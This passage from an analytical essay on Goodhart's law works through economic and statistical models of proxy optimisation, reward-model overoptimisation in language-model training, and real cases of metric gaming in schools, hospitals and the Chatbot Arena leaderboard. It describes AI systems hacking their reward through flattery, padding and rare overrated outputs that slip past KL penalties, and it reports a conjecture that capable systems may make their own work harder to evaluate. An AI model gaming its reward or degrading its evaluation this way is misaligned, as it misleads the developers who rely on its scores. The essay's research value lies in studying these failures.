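The under-investment result follows from a further step, in which Wang and Huang divide the dimensions into those the evaluation rewards and those it ignores. This division is a reasonable description of many evaluations, but it isn't undeniable, and it doesn't follow from having finitely many scores.

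Wang and Huang anticipate part of this objection, replying that a single overall score gives the system only one direction in which to improve and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But the developer's goal in their model is also a single weighted sum, so one direction would be enough if it were the right one. Baker's angle is a better test of whether it is right than the number of scores. In practice no score points in exactly the right direction, so some distortion is very likely, but this argument rests on the limits of what people can observe and foresee.

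Two other features limit what the proposition can show. The amount of effort is fixed, so the reward can't make the system do more. And if the evaluation had no influence (λ = 0), the system would divide its effort perfectly. The reward therefore does nothing useful in this model, although developers use rewards because a system doesn't already do what they want. The proposition shows that the reward distorts effort, but not that it does harm, because it includes no starting point for comparison.

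Wang and Huang also drop much of the original model. Their AI system has no wage, no dislike of risk and no option to work less, and nobody chooses the best bonus. The division of limited effort is the part that carries over from firms to AI training.

### Predicting where a system will cheat

For each dimension, Wang and Huang define a distortion index, D, as the weight the system gives it divided by the weight the developer gives it. They propose calculating D before release to see where hacking is most likely. For example, if human raters prefer pleasing answers to correct but unwelcome ones, a reward trained on their ratings will overvalue pleasing answers, and the index predicts flattery. It also predicts padded answers if the evaluation favours length and the developer doesn't.

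They claim that a measured dimension gets too much effort when D is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. The teacher's example contradicts this. If her weights are 0.9 on basic skills and 0.5 on creative thinking, when both should be 1, then D is below 1 for both. The claim implies that both get less than their ideal five hours. But she has ten hours to spend, and she spends 7.6 on basic skills and 2.4 on creative thinking. The split depends on how each dimension's D compares with the others, so a developer can use the index to help rank the risks but not to predict which side of the ideal each dimension will fall on.

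D is also hard to calculate. Wang and Huang suggest finding r by differentiating the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. The model takes text as input, so someone still has to work out how changing the words affects the text's accuracy or helpfulness. The developer's own weights have to come from experts or users, and someone has to think of an unmeasured dimension before it can be included.

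### Whether more tools must make hacking worse

Wang and Huang claim that hacking gets worse without limit as AI systems gain tools, such as web search or the ability to run code. With T tools there are T(T − 1)/2 pairs, and a system might misuse any of them. If each tool and each pair adds a dimension of quality, ten tools create 55 dimensions and 100 tools create 5,050. If evaluators can run five checks per tool, they can cover 50 of the 55 dimensions with ten tools, but only 500 of the 5,050 with 100.

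These assumptions imply that coverage falls, but not that damage grows. The table below extends the teacher's square-root formula to many equally valuable dimensions. It compares an agent that gives measured dimensions double weight with one that cares only about the score.

| Tools | Share of dimensions checked | Value lost, double weight | Value lost, score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 1.1% | 4.7% |
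| 100 | 10% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

As the evaluation covers less, the damage grows for the agent that cares only about the score, as Wang and Huang expect. For the other agent, the damage rises and then falls, because when the evaluation covers almost nothing, the agent has little to divert its effort towards and follows the goals it has absorbed from the developer. Wang and Huang infer from their main proposition that lower coverage always means more distortion, but that proposition doesn't compare different levels of coverage.

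The danger from extra tools depends heavily on what the system does when nobody is scoring it. The counting argument also rests on the assumptions that every pair of tools is equally important and that each check covers one dimension, although a single test of a finished program can catch mistakes in many steps. Wang and Huang suggest, but haven't run, an experiment in which researchers give one model larger and larger sets of tools and measure its quality on dimensions that no reward covers.

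They also conjecture that a capable enough system will start to weaken the evaluation by producing work that evaluators find harder to judge. They call this the Campbell regime, after Donald Campbell. Beyond some threshold, making the system more capable could then make the results worse for the developer. They say they haven't proved this conjecture and that it needs stronger assumptions than the rest of their paper.

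### When unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had already published a harsher result for AI systems in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a state of the world is a list of features, such as people's health or the beauty of a city. More of any feature is better, every feature uses up resources, and each has a lowest possible level. The proxy includes only some of the features.

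They prove that if optimisation continues until the proxy reaches its maximum, every feature the proxy leaves out ends up at its minimum. Neth restates the proof in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical analysis of the model. Suppose an omitted feature were still above its minimum. Reducing it slightly would leave the proxy unchanged and free some resources, which could then be spent on a feature the proxy counts. The proxy would rise, so it can't have been at its maximum.

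Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's optimiser is like the teacher who spends all ten hours on basic skills, because it doesn't share the developer's goals at all. Wang and Huang's system shares them to some extent, so it usually keeps some effort for unmeasured dimensions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof assumes that every feature the proxy leaves out uses resources that could otherwise raise the proxy. John and colleagues could only suggest that actions which serve the proxy alone often take fewer resources. The theorem would not hold where the features cannot be separated, as would have been the case in Hanoi if killing a wild rat had been the only way to get a tail.

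Neth points out that the theorem also covers proxies that merely correlate with the goal. If someone wants x but maximises y, and both use the same resources, x falls to its minimum no matter how closely the two moved together before. Optimisation can therefore destroy a correlation without any deception or noise.

### The same optimisation from two starting points

Falling to a minimum sounds bad, but Neth notes that the theorem doesn't show that it is. His example has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), neither of which can go below zero. The true value is x + y, and resources limit the possible states to those where

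2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that maximises happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, wherever it starts.

The world's value drops from 6 to 4.25 if it started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. So the same optimiser, with the same proxy and the same distortion, does harm in one case and a little good in the other.

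The optimiser's route can also matter. When happiness and beauty both start at 3, some resources are still unused. An optimiser that used those first would raise happiness to about 3.58 without reducing beauty, for a total of 6.58, before it began to sacrifice beauty. The true value would rise and then fall, much as Gao and colleagues found with language models. Error distributions can produce a similar curve, so its shape alone doesn't identify the cause.

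Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried to guarantee harm by adding a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Roughly, it means that if the lower limits on features are ignored, moving far enough in any direction either uses up the resources or takes value below any given level. They prove that under this condition the loss can be as large as one likes if some unmentioned feature can fall far enough.

Neth objects that the proviso may not hold. In his example, beauty can't go below zero, and this limit protects the world that started with 2 of each. He also objects that compactness is too strict because it excludes any measure of value with a lowest possible level. A proxy can surely do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

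He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance:** every best attainable state keeps at least one unmentioned feature above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at the start, some unmentioned feature is above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the start.

Combined with the theorem, Minimal Balance guarantees distortion and Actual Balance guarantees harm. Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance from both starting points, but it satisfies Actual Balance only when the world starts with 3 of each, because then no amount of happiness without beauty can make up for the loss.

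Actual Balance is a clear condition, but it comes close to assuming the conclusion. In the theorem, the feature falls to its minimum, and Actual Balance stipulates that any such state is worse than the start. The condition is useful as a reminder to check whether gains on the proxy could ever make up for losing some unmeasured thing entirely.

Neth defends this condition by arguing that the world is usually at least somewhat well-rounded already. That is plausible for a university department whose papers have some significance, which they could lose if the department chased publication counts. It is less plausible for an AI system at the start of training, when it produces gibberish and has little quality to lose. The condition is more likely to hold when developers later adjust a model that already writes well. So the theorem can imply harm at one stage of AI training and not at another.

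The theorem also describes only the end state of optimisation. A school that raises its test scores by a few points may never get near that state. Neth acknowledges that the theorem does not show how soon the damage begins, and that the model omits uncertainty and strategic interaction.

### When people manipulate the data

Charles Goodhart returned to his law in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), written with the economist Christopher Hennessy. They consider an algorithm that learns from data that nobody has manipulated and then makes predictions about people who know how it works.

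Suppose a lender scores applicants on how reliably they are likely to repay, adding b points for each unit of a figure x on the application form. An applicant can inflate x by m units at a cost of ½cm². If a point is worth one unit of cost, the applicant inflates x by b/c, which raises the score by b²/c. With b = 2 and c = 4, applicants add half a unit and gain one undeserved point. Halving b would cut that gain to a quarter of a point.

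Hennessy and Goodhart show that, with costs like these, the error from manipulation is proportional to the square of the coefficient b. The penalty in ridge regression, a common technique that statisticians use to stop a formula from fitting noise in the training data, also depends on the squared coefficients.

Their solution is to test each candidate formula on the training data as if people had already manipulated their answers in response to it. In the lender's case, everyone inflates x by the same amount, so subtracting b²/c from every score makes the predictions accurate again. Lucas recommended the same approach for economic forecasts. The approach requires knowing how much manipulation costs, and the Hanoi officials didn't know what it cost to breed rats.

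The lender's measure can still predict accurately when every applicant is gaming it, but some waste remains. Applicants keep spending effort to inflate x because anyone who stopped would look worse than the rest. Hennessy and Goodhart therefore distinguish the formula that predicts best from the one that is best for society, which also accounts for the effort spent on manipulation.

### Which failures the models describe

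Holmstrom and Milgrom's model and its relatives describe both metric gaming and reward hacking in an important group of cases. Teachers who neglect creative thinking and AI systems that neglect accuracy to please raters both shift limited resources from something unrewarded to something rewarded. A result about how such resources are divided applies to both cases if its assumptions hold in both. These models go further than John and colleagues' causal diagram because they can be used to work out how much effort shifts and when the shift is harmful.

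Even when the same equations describe firms and AI training, the parameters that determine the outcome can differ. A teacher on a fixed wage may still put in four good hours, while an AI system trained without a reward learns nothing, so removing the incentive affects the two differently.

The models of neglect also fit some metric gaming badly. The Hanoi rat farmers worked directly against the goal by breeding rats, rather than neglecting part of it. Baker's model can represent this by giving breeding a negative weight in the true contribution, but Wang and Huang's can't, because they assume that more of every dimension is good. In Hennessy and Goodhart's model, manipulation doesn't displace useful work, because the applicants have none to do.

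In all these models, agents also either respond to the reward in the best way available from the start or have an optimiser that eventually finds that response. The models don't explain how an agent finds an exploit, which matters if, as Bartlett's distinction suggests, a process without foresight can reach one only when every step towards it is rewarded.

Neither the teacher model nor the optimiser model covers bubbles. In both, the goal is independent of the agents' beliefs, and the reward rule stays the same whatever other agents expect. In Saxena and colleagues' forecasting market, by contrast, each participant's reward depended on what the others expected.

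## Whether pressure on a measure always ends in harm

A proxy can backfire even when nobody diverts effort or games it. Suppose a regulator only chooses among existing candidates, so more optimisation pressure means a larger pool or a higher bar. In the interview example, where errors followed a normal curve, a larger pool always produced a better hire, but that result may not hold for other kinds of error.

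### A score with rare, enormous errors

Suppose a firm scores job applicants with software that is exactly right 99% of the time. The other 1% of the time, a fault adds between 100 and 1,000 points, with every amount equally likely. The applicants' true values follow a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so in practice any faulty score is higher than every correct one.

The firm hires the top scorer. If no score in the pool is faulty, it gets the best applicant. Otherwise it gets someone whose true value is about zero on average. With 10 applicants, the chance that no score is faulty is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, and the best of 10 has an average true value of 1.54. So the hire's true value averages about 0.90 × 1.54, or 1.4.

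| Applicants | Chance that no score is faulty | Best true value in the pool | True value of the top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 90% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 25 | 78% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 37% | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

The firm does best with a pool of about 25. A larger pool contains better people, but the firm is less likely to hire them. But even with 1,000 applicants, it does no worse than it would by hiring at random.

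When a proxy's error is independent of true value, choosing the applicant with the highest score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. If two applicants have the same error, the better one gets the higher score, so being better can only improve an applicant's chances. A firm that searches too hard with such a proxy can still lose everything it had gained by searching.

The firm would do better again with a far larger pool. With a million applicants, so many faulty scores have errors near the 1,000-point maximum that the top score among them depends on true value, and the hire is worth about 1.7. The decline can last only if the errors have no upper limit.

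### What heavy tails do to the top scores

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases with unlimited errors. The proxy M is again the goal G plus an unrelated error, and the regulator keeps only the fraction of candidates scoring highest on M. They ask whether M and G still correlate within that fraction.

The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions. A **heavy tail** makes extreme values far more common than under a normal curve. In a power law, for example, the chance of exceeding x might fall as 1/x³, so exceeding a value ten times as large is only a thousand times less likely.

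| Goal | Error | Correlation among the top scores | Average goal as selection gets stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Fades to zero, very slowly | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Reaches zero | Levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law | Turns negative, then returns to zero | Rises, then falls back to where it began |
| Power law | Power law with a lighter tail | Approaches 1 | Keeps rising |

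The negative correlation, the strangest of these results, arises because under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs to clear the bar, the further a successful candidate tends to overshoot it. Suppose the bar is 10 and every candidate is worth between 0 and 1, so only those with huge errors pass. With one such law, the average overshoot is half the error needed. A candidate worth 1 needs an error of 9 and, if it passes, scores 14.5 on average. A candidate worth 0 needs an error of 10 and, if it passes, averages 15. Among those who pass, the worse candidates therefore tend to score slightly higher.

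El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, as opposed to a weak one in which the correlation only disappears, and they describe further optimisation as harmful. It is harmful compared with stopping at the best point, but the goal's average value falls only to what the regulator would have got by choosing at random, as in the faulty software example.

In the last row of the table, the proxy becomes more reliable as the regulator selects harder, which is the opposite of Goodhart's law. An investor might see the same effect if a few start-ups are worth thousands of times as much as the rest and estimates of a start-up's worth are rarely wrong by that much.

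The paper also offers a rule of thumb, derived from the case of a limited goal with power-law errors. If proxy and goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller group than the top 49% may be counterproductive, and even at a correlation of 0.99 it is only safe to go down to the top 14%. But with normal errors and a correlation of 0.99, the paper's formula puts the comparable point at roughly one in 50 billion. When both goal and error followed a power law, selection became counterproductive at about one in four million, although the rule of thumb would have put that point at one in 256. So a regulator who knows only the correlation can't tell how selective it is safe to be.

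### When the error depends on the goal

Errors that depend on the goal can do harm even if they are normally distributed. Suppose half of a firm's applicants are worth 1 and always get an interview score that matches their worth. The other half are worth −1, and their scores have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3. If the firm interviews one applicant from each half and picks the higher scorer, it gets the better applicant about three times in four.

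If the firm interviews two random applicants, its hire is worth 0.25 on average, compared with 0 for a random choice. With five applicants, the advantage is gone. With 20, the hire is worth about −0.9, because one of the erratic applicants almost always has an exceptionally good interview.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version of this. When errors are normally distributed but vary more at some levels of true value than at others, choosing the top scorer from ever larger pools leads to an option from whichever level has the most variable errors. If that level is low, the choice ends up worse than random. In one of their simulations, true value eventually fell even though the proxy was accurate on average, with a rank accuracy of 0.83.

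El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the average goal falls without limit even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of the goal. They do this by giving the worst candidates the errors with the heaviest tail.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system whose users come to want more of whatever they have already seen. The designers' test underestimates this effect. Test scores and real satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8 across the candidate algorithms, but the algorithm with the best test score achieves a satisfaction of 986, when 56,539 is attainable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard the toy model as compelling evidence, but it shows how an algorithm that changes its users could produce errors that a test on fixed data would miss.

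Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and goal are unrelated, and define four possible outcomes as optimisation increases:

- **No Goodhart:** the proxy remains correlated with the goal, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- **Benign:** the correlation fades to zero, but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- **Weak:** the average goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
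- **Strong:** the goal approaches its minimum.

"Strong" therefore describes a worse outcome here than it did in 2024. The power-law case in which the goal falls back to its starting level is weak under this definition, although it was strong under the 2024 one.

For a goal and error that jointly follow a normal distribution, they find that when the regulator accepts only scores above a high threshold m,

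average goal ≈ m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error and c is the covariance between them. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, each extra point on the threshold brings about 0.67 points of the goal if c is zero, 0.62 if c is 0.3, and 0.78 if c is −0.3. All three cases are benign, so this kind of dependence changes how much the regulator gains but not the kind of outcome.

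The result requires the goal to vary more than the error. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula would give −0.25, so a higher threshold would make things worse. In that case, however, the proxy and goal would have been negatively correlated from the start, so the failure would have been visible before any optimisation and not caused by it.

In their other example, selecting harder drives the goal towards zero. The goal can't go below zero, the error has a heavy tail, and poor candidates tend to have larger errors. At a selection threshold of m, the goal shrinks roughly as 1/mᵏ⁻¹, where a larger k means a lighter tail. At a threshold of 10, that is about 1/100 when k is 3 and 1/1,000 when k is 4. A lighter tail therefore does more damage, the reverse of what happens when the error is independent of the goal. This is one specially constructed case, but it shows that knowing the tails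 isn't enough to predict the outcome.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually penalise it for moving too far from its original behaviour. The standard penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty can fail if the reward has heavy-tailed errors.

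For example, suppose the original model's chance of producing an answer that scores above t is 1/t³, and training raises this chance to 1/t. If t is 100, the chance goes from one in a million to one in a hundred. That adds about 1.5 to the average reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08. If t is 10,000, the chance goes from one in a trillion to one in ten thousand. The gain in reward is the same, but the divergence is only about 0.002.

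A model could therefore earn a very high average reward by giving vastly overrated answers on rare occasions. Nearly all its other answers would be as good or bad as before, so the penalty would hardly increase. Reward can then grow without limit while true usefulness is no better than the original model's, an outcome Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart.

The trick depends on the heavy tail. If the original chance of scoring above t were e⁻ᵗ, the penalty for the same change would be about 0.94 at t = 100 and 1.0 at t = 10,000, so moving to more extreme scores would not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true usefulness and error are independent and both have light tails, relaxing the penalty raises true usefulness without limit, provided it has no ceiling.

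The first proof shows that such a bad model exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely grow together, which might allow real improvement. The failure also depends on the choice of penalty. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that a penalty based on a different measure, the Rényi divergence, can limit the reward a model gains this way.

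Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two publicly available reward models. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model looked roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If a language model produced the best string they found 1% of the time, its average reward would rise by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of about 13. Their search couldn't cover every possible text, and light-tailed scores are evidence, but not proof, that the errors are light-tailed.

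If reward models have light-tailed errors, heavy tails can't explain the fall in true quality that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues suspect instead that the errors depended on quality, but they say OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier-tailed errors than the ones they tested.

They also give an example of how light tails can fail to help when error depends on true value. True value follows a normal curve, and only candidates with a value between −1 and 1 have any error. They say that the top scorers' true value then approaches 0. It should approach 1, because candidates near 1 need the least error to reach a high score, but true value stops improving in either case.

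Gui and colleagues took real sets of answers and looked for failures among the highest-scoring ones. They tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers to each question. Failures were rare, and all were in code generation.

### Test scores in Chicago

Schools offer a different kind of evidence, because teachers can respond when the stakes rise. The Chicago Public Schools gave nearly all their elementary pupils a standard test every year. In 1996, new leaders made the test matter much more by putting schools with low reading scores on probation, under threat of reorganisation, and by requiring pupils in certain grades to reach minimum scores before moving up.

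Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, searched pupils' answers from 1993 to 2000 for classrooms with two signs that teachers or administrators had altered the tests. One was a jump in scores followed by very little growth, or a fall, the next year. The other was a strange pattern of answers, such as identical blocks from different pupils, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

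In most classrooms the two signs were almost unrelated. But odd jumps in scores were much more common in the classrooms with the strangest answers. Jacob and Levitt used this excess to estimate that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of classrooms each year, or about 200. The method misses subtler cheating, such as allowing extra time.

After 1996, cheating rose sharply in classrooms with many low-achieving pupils, but not in those with average or better pupils. It was also less common where it was harder, such as in mixed-grade classrooms whose pupils sat two different exams at once. These patterns are good evidence that incentives cause gaming, because a general decline in honesty would probably have affected every kind of classroom.

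The cheating findings are weaker evidence that the measure became useless. The Chicago Reporter, describing earlier figures from the same researchers, reported that cheating accounted for no more than 10% of the rise in test scores between 1993 and 1999. Those figures put cheating at only about 2% of classrooms, so its true share of the rise may be larger.

Jacob and Levitt found that pupils in the suspicious classrooms lost most of their gains the following year, while pupils with large gains and ordinary answers kept most of theirs. Many of the gains were therefore probably not faked, but they could still reflect practice at this particular test. Ruling that out would require a second, low-stakes test.

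A target can also change which pupils teachers help, even when nobody cheats. In *Left Behind by Design*, Neal and Schanzenbach (2010) studied the 1996 reforms and No Child Left Behind, the federal law that from 2002 judged schools by how many pupils reached a required standard. They used difference-in-differences, which compares how much results changed for different groups. Reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range, but not for the least advantaged.

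That is to be expected from counting passes, since a pupil who improves a lot but still fails adds nothing to the count. Neal and Schanzenbach's slides quote a press account of teachers being told to "cross off the kids who would never pass" and also those who would pass anyway.

This is distortion, but it isn't clearly harm. The weakest pupils failed to gain rather than losing ground, and average attainment may well have improved. Someone whose goal was higher average scores could call the policy a success, while someone who took its name literally could say it failed the pupils it was meant to help.

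### Waiting times in English hospitals

Some English hospitals appear to have gamed their health targets in the 2000s. Thomas and Uminsky summarise the account by Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood, who described the system as combining targets with "an element of terror". Some hospitals responded to a target for emergency waiting times by cancelling scheduled operations to free up staff. Others kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in corridors and classed them as beds. Officially, 90% of patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of those surveyed said they had been.

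Bevan and Hood compared this with three kinds of gaming under Soviet production targets. Managers avoided beating a target by too much, in case the next one was set higher. Results bunched around the required level. Managers also met targets at the expense of things nobody measured, as did the hospitals that cancelled operations.

The gap between 90% and 69% suggests that official figures exaggerated the hospitals' performance, although patients may also misremember how long they waited. But the gap doesn't show whether waits got longer or shorter. If the true figure had been 50% before the target, hospitals could have cheated on the figures and still treated people much faster than before.

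Other researchers looked for the damage directly. Steven Kelman and John Friedman found that waits became shorter under the emergency waiting target, without the side effects critics had predicted. Carol Propper and colleagues compared waits for hospital treatment in England with those in Scotland, which had not adopted the same regime of targets and penalties. They also found shorter waits in England, without the predicted damage in other areas of care.

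The comparison with Scotland is especially useful because it suggests what might have happened without the targets. Neither finding refutes Bevan and Hood's examples, since a national average can improve while some hospitals cheat. Researchers also can't rule out damage to things nobody recorded. Still, if such targets always made care worse overall, studies like these should have had a good chance of finding it.

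### Whether anyone can test for pressure without failure

John and colleagues' theory is hard to test because they could credit any of these successes to a constraint, such as professional pride in English hospitals or fear of being caught in Chicago schools.

But the mathematical results rule out the broadest version of their claim. With normal, independent errors, selecting harder on an imperfect proxy keeps improving the goal, and no opposing force is needed to prevent a decline. If the goal has a heavier tail than the error, harder selection even narrows the gap between proxy and goal. So imperfection doesn't create pressure towards failure unless something else is present, such as heavy-tailed errors, errors that depend on the goal, or agents with an easy way to raise the score.

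The version about agents can be tested, and it fits the evidence from Chicago fairly well. It predicts more gaming where the stakes rise and less where gaming is difficult, and Jacob and Levitt found both. But classrooms with average or better pupils are a poor example of pressure without much gaming. Probation threatened schools with low scores, so most teachers in these classrooms may have felt little pressure.

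A better test would start with a target that has high stakes, a known way to cheat and a safeguard that supposedly prevents cheating. Researchers would then weaken the safeguard in some randomly chosen places, or strengthen it in places where it was weak. If gaming rose where the safeguard was weakened, or fell where it was strengthened, the pressure had been there all along. If gaming did not change, either the pressure was absent or another safeguard was preventing gaming, and defenders of the theory would have to name that safeguard before the next trial.

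Researchers would also need to measure gaming and the goal separately. The English findings of shorter waits without wider damage count against the prediction that targets make care worse, but they provide little evidence of how much effort hospitals put into improving their figures. Pressure could have led to plenty of gaming even as the system improved.

No such test can show what would happen under much greater pressure. Gui and colleagues show that a proxy that works in a pool of any given size might still fail in a larger one. In one of their simulations, the errors had a tail only slightly heavier than that of a normal distribution. Results kept improving up to the largest pool they tried, 512 candidates, although the theory implies that they must eventually decline. A hospital target that has worked for ten years could also fail once managers' jobs depend on it more heavily. But anyone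 who predicts such a failure should say roughly how much more pressure it would take, because otherwise no amount of success could count as evidence against the prediction.

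## What reward hacking in AI systems shows

Researchers can repeat the same training of an AI system at many levels of optimisation pressure and record the proxy and the goal separately each time, provided they have some way to measure the goal. Nobody can repeat the English hospital targets in this way, for example with twice the pressure on managers.

### Answers judged by a "gold" model

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, which has learned from human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. Asking people to check the results at every stage would be very expensive, so in their 2022 experiments Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a "gold" reward model, whose scores defined how good an answer was. They trained smaller proxy models to imitate its choices on 100,000 pairs of answers. The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers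 in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion.

The researchers then applied pressure in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Under both methods, simple formulas fitted the rise and fall of the gold score:

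best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the distance from the model's original behaviour, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. The number α reflects the gain from optimising, and β reflects the loss that builds up as d grows. With best-of-n, d depends only on n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2, to show the shape of the curve.

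| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

Gao and colleagues arrived at the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers before they ran the experiment with 60,000 to test it. That makes the formula more convincing than a curve fitted to results they already had. The last row of the table is far beyond the range they tested. If the formula still held there, someone would have to choose from about 200 billion answers to lose everything gained, with these invented values. So a falling gold score usually means distortion at first, and harm only much later.

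Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies of any size were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The larger of the two language models trained was no better at exploiting the proxy than the smaller one, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The model with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same.

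The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model, which is the same kind of program as the proxies and may share some of their mistakes. People might also dislike answers that it scores highly. The curves therefore compare the proxies with a better proxy, not with human judgment.

### Why the true reward turns down

The curves show the fall but don't explain it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation for small, fully specified problems, such as a program finding its way across a grid.

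A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Those frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all policies fill a solid shape with flat sides. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more the further its point lies in that direction. Two rewards therefore have an angle between them, and if that angle is zero, they rank every policy the same way.

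Suppose the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is 60 degrees. Training starts inside the shape and moves in the proxy's direction, and each unit of movement adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn. If it turns 45 degrees, away from the true reward's direction, it is then moving at 105 degrees to that direction. Each further unit adds 0.71 to the proxy but takes 0.26 off the true reward. If the path had turned only 20 degrees, the true reward would have kept rising, though more slowly.

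The proxy stays at 60 degrees to the true reward throughout, and the path turns only because it reaches the limits of what is possible. In Baker's model of pay, and in Braganza's simulation, the angle between measure and goal determines how much pursuing the measure helps. Karwowski and colleagues show that the angle isn't enough to determine this when the options have hard limits, since the same proxy can be safe in one environment and damaging in another. Their account also explains why harm tends to come late. Each time the path meets another limit, it points further away from the proxy's own direction, which makes a turn against the true reward more likely.

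They tested how often this happens by running 30,400 experiments in four kinds of simulated environment. The true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of the experiments. They fairly call the effect common but not universal, though the exact percentage means little outside their tests. They made each series of proxies by blending the true reward with a random one in different proportions, and a different blend would have given a different figure. The count also includes drops of any size. In most experiments, the true reward never fell, even when the imperfect proxy was fully optimized. The proxy could still cause distortion in those cases, because the best policy for the proxy need not be the best for the goal.

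Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the theory. They argue that training never satisfies its objective exactly, and that the objective never captures exactly what developers want. They think these gaps plausibly lead to serious failure by default under strong optimisation. Because nobody can tell in advance how much optimisation would cause such a failure, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose AI systems.

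The experiments support only part of this. The true reward usually didn't fall in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, though these were tiny compared with a language model. Gao and colleagues used results at lower optimization pressure to forecast the gold score at higher pressure, but they needed a gold score to do so. A developer whose goal is "answers that are good for people" has no equivalent score. Maier and colleagues' argument is a reason to doubt that anyone can find the breaking point from the proxy alone, but it doesn't show that this point is always near.

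### Twenty-seven versions of one model

Researchers did the selecting in these experiments. AI companies also select when they build several versions of a model and release one, and a public ranking gives them a reason to choose the version that ranks highest.

Chatbot Arena became the best-known such ranking after it opened in 2023. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical method then turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

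*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied records of two million of these contests and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions on the site under false names, without having to publish the scores. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Singh and colleagues couldn't see the hidden versions' scores, so they could show that Meta had the opportunity to pick the highest scorer but couldn't tell whether it did.

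If all 27 versions were equally good, their scores would still differ by luck, and the highest would on average be about two standard errors above the true value. To see how much scores vary, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of about 21 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and choosing the best of 27 such scores would add roughly 21 points to the result. Four other models ranked between the two copies, so a gain of that size can move a model several places.

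According to *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* by LMArena, which runs the ranking, the gain is only about 11 points even after 50 tests, if each version has 3,000 votes. The two estimates are compatible because more votes reduce the effect of luck. The best of 50 is about 2.25 standard errors too high, which implies a standard error of 5 points and a gain of about 10 for the best of 27. LMArena also correctly notes that the bias disappears as new people vote on the released model.

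LMArena has a good case against the largest figures in the paper. In one place Singh and colleagues say that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Both figures come from simulations, and the size of the gain depends on how widely the simulated versions vary, which the authors chose themselves. (Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, while LMArena was defending its own product.)

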